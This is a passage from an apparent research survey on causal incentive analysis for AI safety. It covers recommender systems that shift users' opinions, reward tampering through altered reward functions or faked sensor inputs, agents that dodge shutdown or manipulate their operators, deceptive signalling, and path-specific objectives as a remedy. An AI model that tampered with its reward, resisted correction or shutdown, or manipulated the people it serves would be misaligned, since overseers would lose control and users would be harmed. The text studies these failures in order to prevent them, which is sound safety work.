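The posts still influence the user's opinions, but no path leads from those opinions to the system's utility. With the figures above, the predicted clicks are now 5 for calm posts and 4 for angry ones, so the system shows calm posts. It still has an incentive to control the predicted clicks, so it keeps offering posts that the user likes.

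The prediction has to exclude the effects of earlier posts. If the designers trained the model on users who had already spent weeks reading angry posts, it would predict 8 clicks for angry posts and the system would show them, even though the diagram would still have no path through the user's present opinions. Carey and colleagues make the general point that removing an incentive over one variable helps only if no other variable acts as a proxy for it. *Agent Incentives* suggests training the model to predict how many clicks each post would receive if the user saw it on its own.

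Carey's doctoral thesis, *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (2024), extends the graphical test to sets of variables and defines the target differently. The system maximises the clicks its posts would receive from a user who had seen only inert posts, which don't change anyone's opinions. Nobody can observe these clicks, because real users respond with the opinions they actually have. Carey cites work by Carroll and colleagues that can estimate them, under certain assumptions, from gradual changes in a user's behaviour over many interactions.

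### Two ways to tamper with a reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns to maximise a reward signal. A program usually calculates this signal from information about the world. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes tampering with the program from tampering with the information it receives. The diagram has one intended path and two unintended ones:

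- action → state of the world → reward
- action → reward function → reward
- action → sensors → observation → reward

The paper illustrates the second path with an agent that pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. The user wants diamonds in a goal area, but the reward function initially rewards rocks. If the agent crosses the user's square, the reward function changes to the intended one. The agent can also step on two other squares to switch the value of a rock or a diamond between −1 and +1. An ordinary agent sets both values to +1 and collects everything.

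One remedy is for the agent to judge all future states by the reward function it has now. The agent then gains nothing directly by changing the function. But the future function will determine its later actions, which leaves another path:

action → future reward function → later actions → state → reward

An agent that takes this path into account protects its present reward function, even if the function is wrong. Designers can remove the path by having the agent plan as if its present function will determine all its later actions.

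Designers can also prevent the agent from influencing the reward function by having it learn the user's real wishes directly, or by using the counterfactual construction with a safe default policy.

| Design | What the agent does in the grid |
|---|---|
| Maximise the reward as it arrives | Changes both values and collects rocks and diamonds |
| Use the present function and plan for later changes to it | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
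| Use the present function and ignore later changes to it | Crosses the user's square and collects diamonds |
| Learn what the user really wants | Visits the user as soon as possible, then collects diamonds |
| Use the function that a safe policy would have led to | Predicts that this function rewards diamonds, and collects them |

The third design can waste work, because an agent that ignores later changes may move rocks into the goal area and then have to take them out again when the user corrects it. An agent that knows it is still learning can prepare for several possible goals, but it may disregard a correction that it judges uninformative.

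With direct learning, a path still runs from the agent's action to the information the user gives it, then through the agent's later actions to its reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* applies a second graphical rule to this case. If every path from a variable to the utility passes through the agent's own later actions, the agent's only reason to influence that variable is to make it more informative. The agent therefore has no reason to make the user give a false answer, though it still has the incentive to question the user forcefully, as mentioned earlier.

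These results depend on arrows that the designers leave out of the diagram. The current-function designs require that the reward function affect the world only through the agent's actions. If other people can read the function, the agent may want to change it to convince them that the agent will cooperate. An agent that plans for later changes also needs a reward function that carries no information about how the world works. Otherwise, it might alter the function to learn from the user's reaction. The paper says these assumptions would be easy to miss without careful causal modelling.

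Tampering with inputs needs a different remedy. In another version of the grid, the agent sees only four squares and can cover its view with fake diamonds. If the reward depends on what the agent sees, fake diamonds bring as much reward as real ones. The paper discusses a proposal to calculate the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead, since an agent that has covered its own view can still know that the diamonds aren't there.

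Computing reward from an agent's beliefs creates a causal path from the agent's actions to its reward through the model that forms those beliefs. One version of the model might represent 90% confidence in a state as (0.9, 0.1) and another as (0.1, 0.9), so changing the model could reverse which state the reward function rewards. An agent that plans as if its current model will stay in use has no reason to make such a change. The reward function must still interpret the beliefs correctly, and the agent must be able to observe whether it has finished the task.

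In principle, a reward based on the whole history can also prevent input tampering. In the grid, it could require the agent to go up one square, then right, and then stop. Anyone who could write that reward could program the moves directly, so this approach has little practical use.

### A balanced agent takes the causal test

Carey and Everitt note that utility indifference, the balancing method from earlier, also removes the instrumental control incentive over the shutdown instruction, without removing an arrow from the diagram. A path still runs from the agent's action, through the button, to its utility. But the two effects along this path cancel, so a balanced agent expects the same utility whether or not somebody presses the button. Replacing the button's position with the one that another action would have produced therefore makes no difference to the utility it expects.

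They cancel only if the agent can't link the press to its luck. In the asteroid example, a balanced agent with the arm expects 100, because the arm presses the button whenever the asteroid strikes. Suppose the agent kept the arm's balancing term of 50, but the button had the same 10% chance of being pressed as when the agent does nothing. The agent would then expect only 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 100 = 10.9. Because this differs from 100, the agent has an instrumental control incentive over the button.

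Even without the arm, a balanced agent neglects its shutdown equipment and has no reason to make sure people give it the right instruction. In the previous section's counterexample, where the agent manipulates its operator for an unrelated reward, the operator's expected utility is −1/4, whereas an immediate shutdown would give him 0. The agent passes the causal test because it doesn't use the instruction as a means to anything, but it changes the instruction as a side effect, which harms the operator.

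Designers also want the agent to act on the instruction. In *Agent Incentives*, an agent has a response incentive on a variable if every optimal policy would sometimes decide differently when someone sets that variable to another value. A diagram admits a response incentive if a directed path runs from the variable to the decision even after removing the information arrows that can't help the agent, given what else it knows.

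This incentive is desirable for a shutdown button but can be a problem elsewhere. In one example, a system predicts students' grades from their gender and high school. Race affects which school they attend, and school affects grades, so the system may have an incentive to respond to race even though it doesn't observe it. It has no such incentive for gender, which doesn't help it predict grades in this example.

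### Obedience, vigilance and caution

An agent can respond correctly to a request and still fail to shut down, for example because it has built other agents that keep running. Carey and Everitt therefore separate the agent's response from the shutdown itself:

first action → human's request → second action → shutdown → human's utility

They call an agent "shutdown instructable" if it meets three conditions:

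1. The agent is obedient. If somebody sets the request to "shut down", the agent and everything it has built shut down with probability 1.
2. The agent ensures that the human is vigilant. A vigilant human requests a shutdown whenever, given what she can see, she would be worse off on average if the agent carried on.
3. The agent is cautious. If it shut down, the human's expected utility would be at least 0, which stands for a neutral outcome.

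Without the third condition, an agent could make itself so indispensable that a vigilant human would never want to turn it off.

Carey and Everitt prove that if an agent meets all three conditions, the human's expected utility is at least 0. Whenever shutting down is better given what the human sees, she requests it and the agent obeys. Otherwise, carrying on is at least as good as shutting down. She therefore does at least as well on average as if the agent had always shut down, which caution guarantees would be worth at least 0.

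The conditions include both causal requirements and requirements on averages. Obedience concerns an intervention on the request, so it covers requests that the human would never normally make. Caution constrains only an average. If a shutdown is equally likely to be worth 10 or −8, its average value is 1, so the agent counts as cautious even though half of its shutdowns would do harm.

The three conditions don't rule out all manipulation. Carey and Everitt imagine an agent that cures cancer and manipulates a person into giving it more computing power. If the person is better off on balance, vigilance doesn't require her to stop the agent.

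An agent might also do what a person wants while ignoring what she says. Carey and Everitt's running example is a chatbot whose user may want to end the conversation. One policy is to manipulate the user and then do the opposite of what she asks. In their model, the chatbot can still work out what she wants, so it shuts down whenever she needs it to. But if she came to care only about being obeyed, this policy would give her −1, compared with 0 for a shutdown.

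An agent is "non-obstructive" if, after certain changes in the human's wishes and behaviour, the human would still do at least as well with the agent as with a shutdown. It has been proved that an agent has this property for every change that preserves the human's vigilance if and only if it is obedient and ensures vigilance. If an agent sometimes disobeys or lets vigilance lapse, some change of wishes would make the human arbitrarily badly off.

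Designing an agent to maximise a task reward subject to all three conditions would require writing down the human's true utility, because vigilance and caution are defined by it. Anyone who could do that could tell the agent to maximise that utility directly. Carey and Everitt hope that designers can approximate vigilance and caution, for example by having AI advisers debate a plan in front of the human or by penalising actions with large or irreversible effects. Obedience doesn't depend on human values, but someone still has to define "shutdown". Cutting the power is enough for a simple machine, but it could be dangerous if the machine runs an electricity network, or useless if the machine has handed its work to other agents.

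### Who draws the diagram, and does the agent know it?

All these tests assume that the diagram is right. *Agent Incentives* points out that designers often know part of the structure because they built the agent and wrote its objective, but that diagrams cannot easily represent causal relationships that change over time. *A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (2026) gives a procedure for adding utility nodes to a causal graph of the other variables. It creates a utility node for each variable that contributes value of its own, with arrows from that variable and the variables it directly affects. Someone still has to provide the causal graph and work out what value each variable contributes.

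In *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025), a language-model agent draws a causal influence diagram of its task before it acts, uses the diagram to choose its actions, and revises it as it learns more. People can inspect the diagram, but its quality depends on how well the agent understands the situation.

The diagrams describe an agent that makes optimal decisions. Whether a trained system behaves this way depends partly on what it has learned about its environment. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that any agent that performs close enough to optimally on a wide enough range of goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment, and gives algorithms that recover this model from the agent's policy. The theorem applies only to agents that don't choose at random and can observe the whole state of their environment. *General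 Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both restrictions and shows that less general agents must have such models too.

These results make it more plausible that a capable agent would discover a path to its reward that its designers overlooked. But a predictive model need not use the same variables as a designer's diagram. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers use "world model" for many things, including video generators and learned simulators, and that such a model need not capture every aspect of the environment. A recommender could accurately predict how many clicks each sequence of posts will get without representing the user's opinions separately. It could still learn by trial and error to show her angry posts because they lead to more clicks.

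## How does a path-specific objective make an agent disregard one route to reward?

The redesigned recommender gains nothing by changing its users' opinions, because its designers replaced real clicks with predictions that leave those changes out. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) generalizes this repair. Designers specify which part of the world the agent should not use to gain reward. The agent then scores each action as if it had no effect on that part.

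### Delicate parts of the world

The method splits the state of the world at each time step into a robust part, S, and a delicate part, Z. A state is delicate if it is subtle, meaning hard to write a reward for, and manipulable, meaning easy to harm by deliberate action. For example, the political beliefs of a recommender's users are delicate, while its bandwidth use can count as robust because its designers know how much the reward should penalize it.

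Farquhar and colleagues give five reasons why a state may be subtle:

- **It has no proper ranking.** There may be no right order in which to rank people's political views, or it may be wrong for a company to write one down.
- **It is vague.** A ranking may exist that nobody trusts the designers to describe.
- **The reward is unenforceable.** If Z is the program that calculates the reward, an agent that has altered the program may no longer lose reward for altering it.
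- **The reward would be illegal.** Paying an agent to move the market price of an asset may amount to market manipulation.
- **The agent has a limited role.** Another system may rely on Z as a measure of the agent's performance. Judges similarly apply the law as it stands and ignore the political consequences.

In all five cases, leaving Z out of the reward function isn't enough. If Z affects S and S brings reward, the agent still has a reason to control Z, just as the original recommender had a reason to control its users' opinions.

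Removing that reason makes an agent safe only if Z is also stable, meaning that actions not aimed at Z are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues compare a state that is manipulable but stable to a puzzle box, which comes apart easily when pressed in the right places but survives fumbling and even use as a mallet.

### An effect along some paths only

To leave out the route through Z, designers have to separate an action's effect along some causal paths from its effect along others. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, a paper that first appeared in 2001, shows how. One of its examples is a drug that gives some patients a headache. They take aspirin for it, and the aspirin also affects the disease:

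drug → disease, and drug → headache → aspirin → disease

Suppose the manufacturer can remove the headache and wants to know whether the drug would still work. A trial that gave everybody the same dose of aspirin wouldn't answer this, because people take different amounts of aspirin for other reasons. The right comparison gives each patient the drug together with the amount of aspirin that this patient would have taken without it. Pearl calls the resulting change in recovery the natural direct effect:

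E[Y(drug, Z without the drug)] − E[Y(no drug)]

Here Y is recovery and Z is the patient's aspirin intake. The drug's natural direct effect is zero for a patient who takes aspirin only when treated and for whom the drug works only with aspirin. Yet the drug would cure her if a doctor prescribed it with aspirin.

Pearl extends the idea to any chosen set of paths. Each variable's inputs along the chosen arrows of the causal model take the values that follow from the real action, while its inputs along the other arrows take the values that would have followed from a reference action. The path-specific effect is the total effect of the real action in this altered model.

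### The default course

In the path-specific objective, the cause is the agent's action a and the outcome is its total reward U. Designers choose a default action ā, which plays the part of "no drug", and cut every route by which the agent could affect Z. Apart from a constant, the score of action a is then

U(a, Z under ā)

This is the reward that a would bring if the delicate state developed as it would have after ā. The calculation assumes that the agent will later follow the policy it currently expects to use.

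If the recommender's default is to show calm posts, a moderate user stays moderate in the calculation. Angry posts then score 4 clicks and calm posts 5, so the system shows calm ones.

However, the objective doesn't reward the system for keeping her moderate. If an election is about to make her angry whatever she reads, her anger is part of the default course. Angry posts then score 8 and calm posts 3, so the system shows her angry posts. Farquhar and colleagues want an agent that doesn't intend to affect Z, which is different from an agent that tries to keep Z constant.

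An agent that intervenes on its shutdown button ignores the coin that decides whether the button will go down. Under a path-specific objective, the button's default course still depends on that coin, so the agent correctly makes a paperclip on heads and a staple on tails. It still can't gain by tampering with the button, because nothing it does changes the default course.

### Why no control incentive remains

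In the general diagram, the agent's action, the robust state and the delicate state can each influence both parts of the next state. The proof that the agent has no instrumental control incentive over Z takes four steps.

1. Cut the arrows from the action to Z and from S to Z, at the present step and all later ones. The arrows from S have to go too, because otherwise the agent could reach Z in two steps by way of S.
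2. No directed path now runs from the action to any later value of Z. By the graph criterion from the previous section, the trimmed diagram admits no instrumental control incentive over Z.
3. By Pearl's definition, the effect of a along the remaining arrows equals its total effect in a model where Z takes its default values. That is U(a, Z under ā) minus the reward for ā. The subtracted amount is the same for every a, so it makes no difference to the agent's choice.
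4. An agent that maximises the path-specific objective in the real environment therefore chooses as an ordinary maximiser would in the trimmed one, and it has the incentives of the trimmed diagram.

The arrows out of Z stay in place, so the agent can take account of a user's opinions when it chooses what to show her.

### Three ways to estimate it

Someone has to work out how Z would develop by default. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three methods, which they call a policy baseline, a state baseline and a fixed state.

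| Default course | What designers do | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted policy | Calculate how Z would develop if the agent followed a policy they trust | A good enough simulation of the whole system |
| Assumed rule | Write down how Z tends to change from one step to the next | Knowledge of how Z develops naturally |
| Frozen state | Keep Z at a recorded value | A record of Z, and little natural change |

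They consider the trusted policy the most principled choice and the others rules of thumb. In the election example, a good simulation would include the user's coming anger, as would a rule that allowed for elections. If the system instead treated her opinions as frozen, it would plan for a moderate reader until her opinions changed.

Whichever method the designers use, the default values must not depend on the agent's action, even indirectly. Suppose they freeze a user's opinions at values recorded an hour after she has read the posts. The posts have already changed her opinions by then, so a path still runs from the action through her opinions to the reward, and the agent again has an incentive to influence them.

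The default should also not depend on the policy that the agent is still learning, because the usual proofs that a learning algorithm settles on a best policy assume a fixed target. *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* tied the channel to the agent's own choice of actions, which is why Taylor's rule sometimes had only a random mixture of actions as its solution.

The default also determines which of a person's preferences count. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* gives the example of Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would want more of them if he became a believer. Suppose he is a believer when a system records his preferences. If the system keeps using that record, it will go on showing him conspiracy theories, and if he loses interest, it will try to revive it. A system that makes a new record before each decision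 would respond to his change of mind.

The same paper groups the work of Farquhar and colleagues with objectives that score outcomes by the preferences people would have had without the system. It objects that such objectives leave out helping people improve on those preferences. This matters most for teaching assistants and therapy chatbots, since people use them in order to change.

### A person on the path

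Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. If the agent goes the long way, the ice cream melts and the agent earns a reward of 1. The short way would earn 10, but a person is blocking it. The agent can push the person into the river, which earns nothing in itself but opens the short way. The designers treat the person's position as the delicate state and freeze it at its present value.

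| Plan | Reward in the real environment | Score with the person held on the path |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long way | 1 | 1 |
| Keep trying the short way | 0 | 0 |
| Barge, then take the short way | 10 | 0 |
| Barge, then take the long way | 1 | 1 |

An ordinary agent pushes the person off the path and takes the short way for a reward of 10. The path-specific agent calculates as if the person would stay on the path after a push and still block the short way, so it takes the long way for a reward of 1.

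The bottom row of the table ties with the top one because these payoffs don't penalize delay. Any small penalty per step would break the tie. But the objective itself only removes what the agent would have gained from the push, and adds no penalty for pushing.

If the person falls in by accident, the agent begins its next decision with him in the river. It now treats his position there as fixed in its calculation, finds the short way open, and takes it to earn 10. Its reward gives it no reason to help him out.

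To compare the agents, Farquhar and colleagues also scored them with a penalty of 11 for barging, which was hidden from the agents. One version of the path-specific agent had a 10% chance of acting at random at each step, so it sometimes pushed the person in by mistake.

| Agent | Average reward | Average with the hidden penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10 | −1 |
| Path-specific | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, with random mistakes | 1.43 | 0.9 |

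The clumsy agent makes up for some of the penalty by using the short way once it is open. An agent that always took the long way would incur the same penalty for its mistakes and get less reward afterwards. In a world this small, designers could add the penalty to the reward, but the method is meant for states where nobody can specify the penalty.

### Recommenders that make their users predictable

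The larger test uses a simulation from *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020), which studies how learning systems can improve their results by changing the people they serve. In the simulation, a recommender sees what type of user has arrived and chooses a type of article to show. Users visit more often when they like what they see, and they become more interested in whatever the recommender shows them.

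Each recommender is trained only to predict the next click, so its own training doesn't reward it for having changed a user. But Krueger and colleagues added an outer process, population-based training, which runs many recommenders side by side and regularly replaces the worst with copies of the best. If a recommender happens to make its users more predictable, it scores well and the process copies it. With population-based training, the recommenders became accurate sooner, and users' interests changed faster and further.

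The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. If a learner influences its users in a way that brings a later benefit, that benefit goes to whichever learner arrives next.

Krueger and colleagues first tried this on two very simple problems. In one, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting gains half a point now but loses a whole point in the next round. The training rewards only the present round, so the agent should defect. Agents trained without the outer process almost always defected, but those in large populations with it often learned to cooperate with their future selves. Context swapping brought cooperation down to nearly its normal level, although it still reached 20% in one setting with only ten agents. In the recommender simulation, context swapping did not work well.

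Farquhar and colleagues ran the simulation for 2,000 steps with 10 types of user, 10 types of article and 20 environments. The outer process copied the best recommenders every 10 steps. The researchers treated users' preferences as delicate and users' loyalty to the service as robust, because they thought a company may fairly win loyalty by serving people well.

The path-specific objective enters through the score that decides which recommenders to copy. The experiment calculated that score with users' preferences on a default course, in three variants:

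- **Frozen state:** users keep the preferences they started with.
- **Trusted policy:** users develop the preferences they would have had if the recommender had chosen articles at random.
- **Assumed rule:** each user's favourite type of article becomes slightly more of a favourite at every step.

Over 100 runs with different random seeds, all three variants slowed the drift in preferences compared with ordinary training, and the trusted policy did slightly better than the other two. Loyalty changed about as fast as before, as the designers intended. Accuracy did not drop meaningfully, and each variant added less than 15% to the training time.

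Context swapping seemed to work at first because it slowed learning, and a recommender that has learned little changes its users little. But moving recommenders between groups of users also kept them from overfitting to one group, which eventually made them more accurate and increased the drift. Farquhar and colleagues see two flaws in the method. Learners return to the same environments after a fixed number of steps, so the incentive weakens but doesn't disappear. The copies also diverge over time, whereas a proper default course restarts from the current state at each decision.

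The experiment was a favourable test because the researchers had written the rules for how preferences change and could use them to calculate a default course. Even so, preferences kept drifting under every variant, for reasons the next section covers.

### When the forbidden route is the only one

Cutting a path removes the agent's good reasons for using it along with the bad ones. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) shows this with two small games in which one player sends signals to another.

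In one game, a signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. It defends or retreats, and the other player sees this move and decides whether to attack. The signaller gets 2 if it escapes attack, and another 1 if it defends when strong or retreats when weak. A weak signaller gets 2 by bluffing that it is strong, but 1 by retreating, because a retreat invites attack. Sahbane and colleagues trained a signaller with the arrow from its move to the other player's decision cut from the causal diagram. In training, its move then affected only whether it got the 1 for matching its strength, so it learned to retreat when weak.

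In the other game, the second player bets on a number that only the signaller can see, and the signaller earns only through that bet. The signaller usually gains when the bet is right, but one time in ten it gains more from a particular wrong bet. With the arrow cut, every signal scores the same, so the signaller doesn't learn to report the number honestly either.

Sahbane and colleagues prefer a "shield", which checks each new policy for deception and rejects any that fail. The shielded signaller learned the best honest policy in both games. But the shield starts from a policy already known to be safe and checks every possible situation, which may be impractical outside games of this size.

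### Earlier proposals as special cases

Farquhar and colleagues argue that several earlier designs were path-specific objectives all along, each with its own delicate state and default course.

| Earlier proposal | Delicate state | Default course |
|---|---|---|
| Reward that would have been in the envelope if the agent had stayed off | Reward function | Trusted policy |
| Judging the future by the present reward function | Reward function | Frozen state |
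| Predicting clicks from a model of the user's original opinions | Opinions | Frozen state |
| Decoupled approval | Process that produces the reward | Another action drawn from the agent's own policy |
| Context swapping | Users' preferences | Another copy of the environment |
| Taylor's rule for ignoring a channel | The channel | The agent's own choice of actions |

Decoupled approval, a method from 2020, rewards the agent for a different action from the one it took, so the agent doesn't benefit from tampering with the reward during an action. Taylor's three-sided die is another method of this kind, in which the button is the delicate state and the die determines what happens to it.

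The top three rows fit closely and the rest more loosely. Decoupled approval and Taylor's rule both use a default that depends on the agent's current policy, which Farquhar and colleagues advise against, and context swapping only weakens the incentive. The comparison is still useful because it shows that every proposal depends on its delicate state being stable. According to Farquhar and colleagues, nobody had acknowledged this assumption before.

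### What experiments cannot settle

The score U(a, Z under ā) combines two courses of events, only one of which can happen. Researchers can still obtain it by experiment over a single time step, as long as no hidden factor affects both Z and the reward. They can try ā on some users to see how Z develops, then try a on others while setting Z to those values. This method does not work over more than one step.

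Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, found out exactly when it fails. The culprit is a variable they call a "recanting witness". The action affects this variable along a path that the analysis keeps, and the variable then affects the outcome along two paths, one kept and one cut. It must therefore behave as if the agent had taken a along one path and ā along the other. (The 2022 paper prints this condition with an extra "no" that reverses it, but applies it correctly.)

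Avin and colleagues give the example of AZT, an early AIDS drug. AZT can cause pneumonia, which affects survival both directly and through the antibiotics that doctors prescribe for it. No experiment can measure how AZT would affect survival if antibiotics were prescribed as they would have been without AZT, because pneumonia is a recanting witness. Experiments can answer the same question about painkillers, because the headaches that AZT causes affect survival only through the painkillers.

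In the diagram with robust and delicate states, the robust state after one step, S₁, is a recanting witness. The objective counts its direct effect on the reward but leaves out its effect through the next delicate state, Z₂.

Avin and colleagues prove their result with two models that make the same predictions for every possible experiment. Their numbers can also be applied to a recommender. Suppose a user may or may not return to a site the next morning, and by the evening she likes the site if and only if she returned. The system earns 1 if she returned or likes the site, and 0 otherwise. Returning is the robust state, liking the site is the delicate state, and calm posts are the default.

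| | Model 1: returns after calm posts | Model 1: returns after angry posts | Model 2: returns after calm posts | Model 2: returns after angry posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third of users | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Another third | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| The remaining third | Yes | No | No | No |

In both models, two thirds of users return after calm posts and one third after angry ones, so we can't tell the models apart with any trial. The path-specific score for angry posts is the fraction of users who would return after angry posts or would like the site after calm ones. That is everyone in model 1, but only two thirds of users in model 2. Calm posts score 2/3 in both. The system should therefore show angry posts if model 1 is right, and has no reason to prefer them if model 2 is right.

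In a simulation, designers can run the same user twice with the same random inputs, once for each action, and see which kind of user she is. Outside a simulation, they need an assumption that experiments can't check. For instance, they might assume that how a user responds to calm posts is independent of how she would respond to angry ones. The score for angry posts would then be 7/9, which is wrong in both models.

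An inaccurate estimate of the default course makes the agent misjudge its actions. Farquhar and colleagues point out that all three of their ways of setting the default course still remove the incentive to control Z, because the agent's action doesn't affect the estimate. Designers still have to draw the causal graph and measure the delicate state at least partly, which is hard when that state consists of somebody's beliefs.

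## Does an agent without the incentive still have the influence?

A path-specific objective changes how an agent scores its actions, but not the effects those actions have. The recommender calculates as if posts had no effect on the user's opinions, though they have the same effect as before. The system gains nothing by changing her opinions, but it may still change them while it pursues clicks. Farquhar and colleagues warn alongside their proof that an agent with no control incentive over a state can still affect that state systematically, as a side effect.

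In the earlier example, the system showed a moderate user calm posts because she would click on more of them. Suppose another moderate user would click on six angry posts but only five calm ones. The same system shows her angry posts, and they make her angry. A system trying to make her angry would have chosen the same posts. Farquhar and colleagues raise this possibility for users whose present views make radicalising material the most interesting content available. They call such effects "incentivized side-effects" and leave them for future work.

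### Accidents and intentions

Path-specific objectives therefore depend on the delicate state being stable, like the puzzle box, which survives accidents but not deliberate tampering.

Farquhar and colleagues compare this to the difference between safety and security in computing. Suppose a website makes its users type "Delete my_repo" before it deletes a code repository. This makes accidental deletion unlikely but doesn't stop anyone who wants to delete the code. A secret password would guard against both accidental and deliberate deletion. The path-specific method suits parts of the world that resemble the site without the password, where accidents are unlikely but a determined agent could easily do damage.

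A single example of harm from ordinary behaviour shows that a state is unstable, but proving stability is much harder. If deliberate action can harm a state, an agent could take the same action for an unrelated reason, so no delicate state is stable against everything an agent might do. Stability is a matter of degree and depends on what the agent is likely to do. Farquhar and colleagues think it is reasonable to assume stability for systems that designers can isolate, such as the program that calculates a reward, and for things that already withstand pressure from many sides, such as political preferences. The assumption about political preferences is less convincing for a recommender that supplies most of what somebody reads.

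### Drift without a motive

In the recommender simulation, removing the incentive slowed the drift in users' preferences but didn't stop it. Preferences also drifted when Farquhar and colleagues tried a recommender that learned nothing and chose every article at random. A random recommender has no goal, so an incentive can't explain its effect. The drift came from the simulation's rules, under which users become more interested in whatever they see.

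An accurate recommender increases this drift by showing people more of what they already like. Suppose a user's interest is 2.1 in sport and 1.9 in music, and each article adds 0.01 to her interest in its topic. After a hundred random articles, the figures are about 2.6 and 2.4, so sport still accounts for roughly 52% of her interest. After a hundred articles about sport, they are 3.1 and 1.9, and sport accounts for 62%. The recommender that shows her only sport may be choosing the topic she prefers at each step, without trying to change her interests.

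The path-specific objective removed the advantage that recommenders gained by making their users more predictable. It did not remove the effect of showing people articles at all, or the further effect of showing them their favourites.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* cites this experiment as evidence that many real domains are unstable. One simulation can't establish this, since the researchers wrote the drift into its rules. But the paper uses the point to argue for a broader definition of an incentive to influence people, and that argument doesn't depend on how common instability is. Under this definition, an objective creates such an incentive if pursuing it successfully makes people's preferences develop differently from how they would have without the system.

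Suppose designers reward an agent only for being as random as possible. The best policy is then completely random, and people's preferences play no part in choosing it. If the random actions shift those preferences, the agent has an incentive to influence them under the broader definition, but not an instrumental control incentive. Designers can't apply the broader definition by looking for a path in a diagram, because they have to know what the system will do to people and what would have happened otherwise.

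### The sword and the mace

A side effect can also follow the forbidden route so closely that the agent behaves as if it still had the incentive. Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman described such a case in 2021, and Farquhar and colleagues relate it to the problem of stability. An algorithm in a mobile game chooses opponents for new players, aiming to maximise what the new players spend. It can match a beginner with a stronger player who carries an expensive weapon. The beginner loses, decides the weapon made the difference, and buys one.

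The designers want the algorithm to stop exploiting beginners' opinions of the weapons, so they use the same fix as for the recommender. The algorithm must predict what a beginner would buy after the match if she still ranked the weapons as she did before it.

This works in Armstrong and Gorman's first version. The shop sells a longsword and the Flaming Poisoning Raging Sword of Doom, which is flashier but no better in a fight. Say that they cost 5 and 20. The beginner knows at first that they are equally good. Losing to either sword teaches her the same thing about fighting, namely that swords are useful, but losing to the flashy one also makes her overrate it. With her original ranking, she would buy the cheaper sword after either match. Both matches therefore score 5, and the algorithm has no reason to choose the flashy opponent. (It has no reason to avoid that opponent either.)

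The second version replaces the flashy sword with the Flaming Poisoning Raging Mace of Doom, which is as good as the longsword but handles differently. A beginner who loses to it overrates it and also starts to learn how to use a mace.

| Opponent's weapon | What the beginner learns to use | Her ranking | What she buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longsword | Sword | Both equal | Longsword, for 5 |
| Mace | Mace | Mace is better | Mace, for 20 |
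| Mace, with her original ranking | Mace | Both equal | Unknown |

To score a match against the mace, the algorithm needs the bottom row, but its data never include a beginner in that position. Two rules fit all its data. The first is that beginners buy the weapon they rank highest, or the cheaper one if they rank both equally, which predicts a purchase of 5 in the bottom row. The second is that beginners buy the weapon they have learned to use, which predicts a purchase of 20. If the algorithm adopts the second rule, it scores the mace match at 20 and the longsword match at 5, so it keeps recommending the mace.

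Armstrong and Gorman attribute the problem to mutual information, which measures how much you can learn about one variable from another. Suppose half the beginners meet each opponent. In the mace version, you can infer from a beginner's skill exactly how she ranks the weapons, so the two variables share one bit of information. In the sword version, every beginner learns the same skill, so you can infer nothing from it about her ranking, and the variables share zero bits. The skill is the kind of proxy Carey and colleagues had warned about, and it makes the repair fail even though the designers have correctly identified the opinion they want to protect.

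### A world that never occurs

The algorithm can't fill in the bottom row by watching more matches. To estimate that row directly, it would have to average the purchases of beginners who met the mace and kept their original ranking. No such beginners exist, so the average is undefined. The 2015 balancing term had the same problem when an agent was certain that somebody would press its button.

An experiment could help if it removed beginners' admiration for the mace without changing what they had learned about using it. But this would be hard to do, because the skill and the ranking both reflect what a beginner thinks about swords and maces.

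A few exceptions might give the algorithm some data but still mislead it. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who ignores the weapons' relative power, so her ranking stays the same, but buys the mace because she likes how it looks. If she is the only beginner to encounter the mace and keep her original ranking, the algorithm will use her purchase to predict everybody else's. Taylor's agent with the three-sided die had a similar weakness, because it planned around what people would do in extremely rare circumstances.

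A learning system with plenty of data would fill in the missing row by generalising from other cases. Armstrong and Gorman expect such a system to lean towards the old, manipulative choice. Before the designers intervene, mace skill is already associated with high spending. Fixing the ranking may weaken this association, but it is not guaranteed to remove it.

The second rule may also be true. If beginners buy whatever they have learned to use, then 20 is the correct score for the mace match, and the algorithm earns it along a path that the designers left open. Even if the algorithm had a perfect causal model, the beginner would still overrate the mace as a side effect of learning to use it.

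### A new name and a larger graph

The researchers who developed the incentive framework accepted that an agent can influence a variable it has no incentive to control. *Agent Incentives* renamed Carey and colleagues' "control incentive" an "instrumental control incentive", which makes clear that the agent must be using the variable as a means to its utility.

This makes the claim more accurate, but it doesn't protect the beginner. Calling the change in her ranking a side effect may also make it sound more haphazard than it is. With a close enough proxy, the algorithm chooses the mace opponent as consistently as if it were exploiting her ranking on purpose.

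Holtman replied by redrawing the graph. In this version, an arrow from skill to ranking connects the two. A direct arrow from the choice of opponent to purchases, which Armstrong and Gorman had left out, covers all other effects on purchases. For example, a beginner who loses all her possessions to an opponent will spend money on replacements. The designers can then have the algorithm use the beginner's original skill as well as her original ranking. The mace match now gains nothing through either variable, whichever rule about purchases is true.

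Designers can repeat this repair only for the proxies they find. Each repair also makes the algorithm ignore another real consequence of its choices. After enough repairs, it will ignore nearly everything an opponent can do to a player, and Holtman remarks that a random number generator would then be a less cumbersome way to choose opponents.

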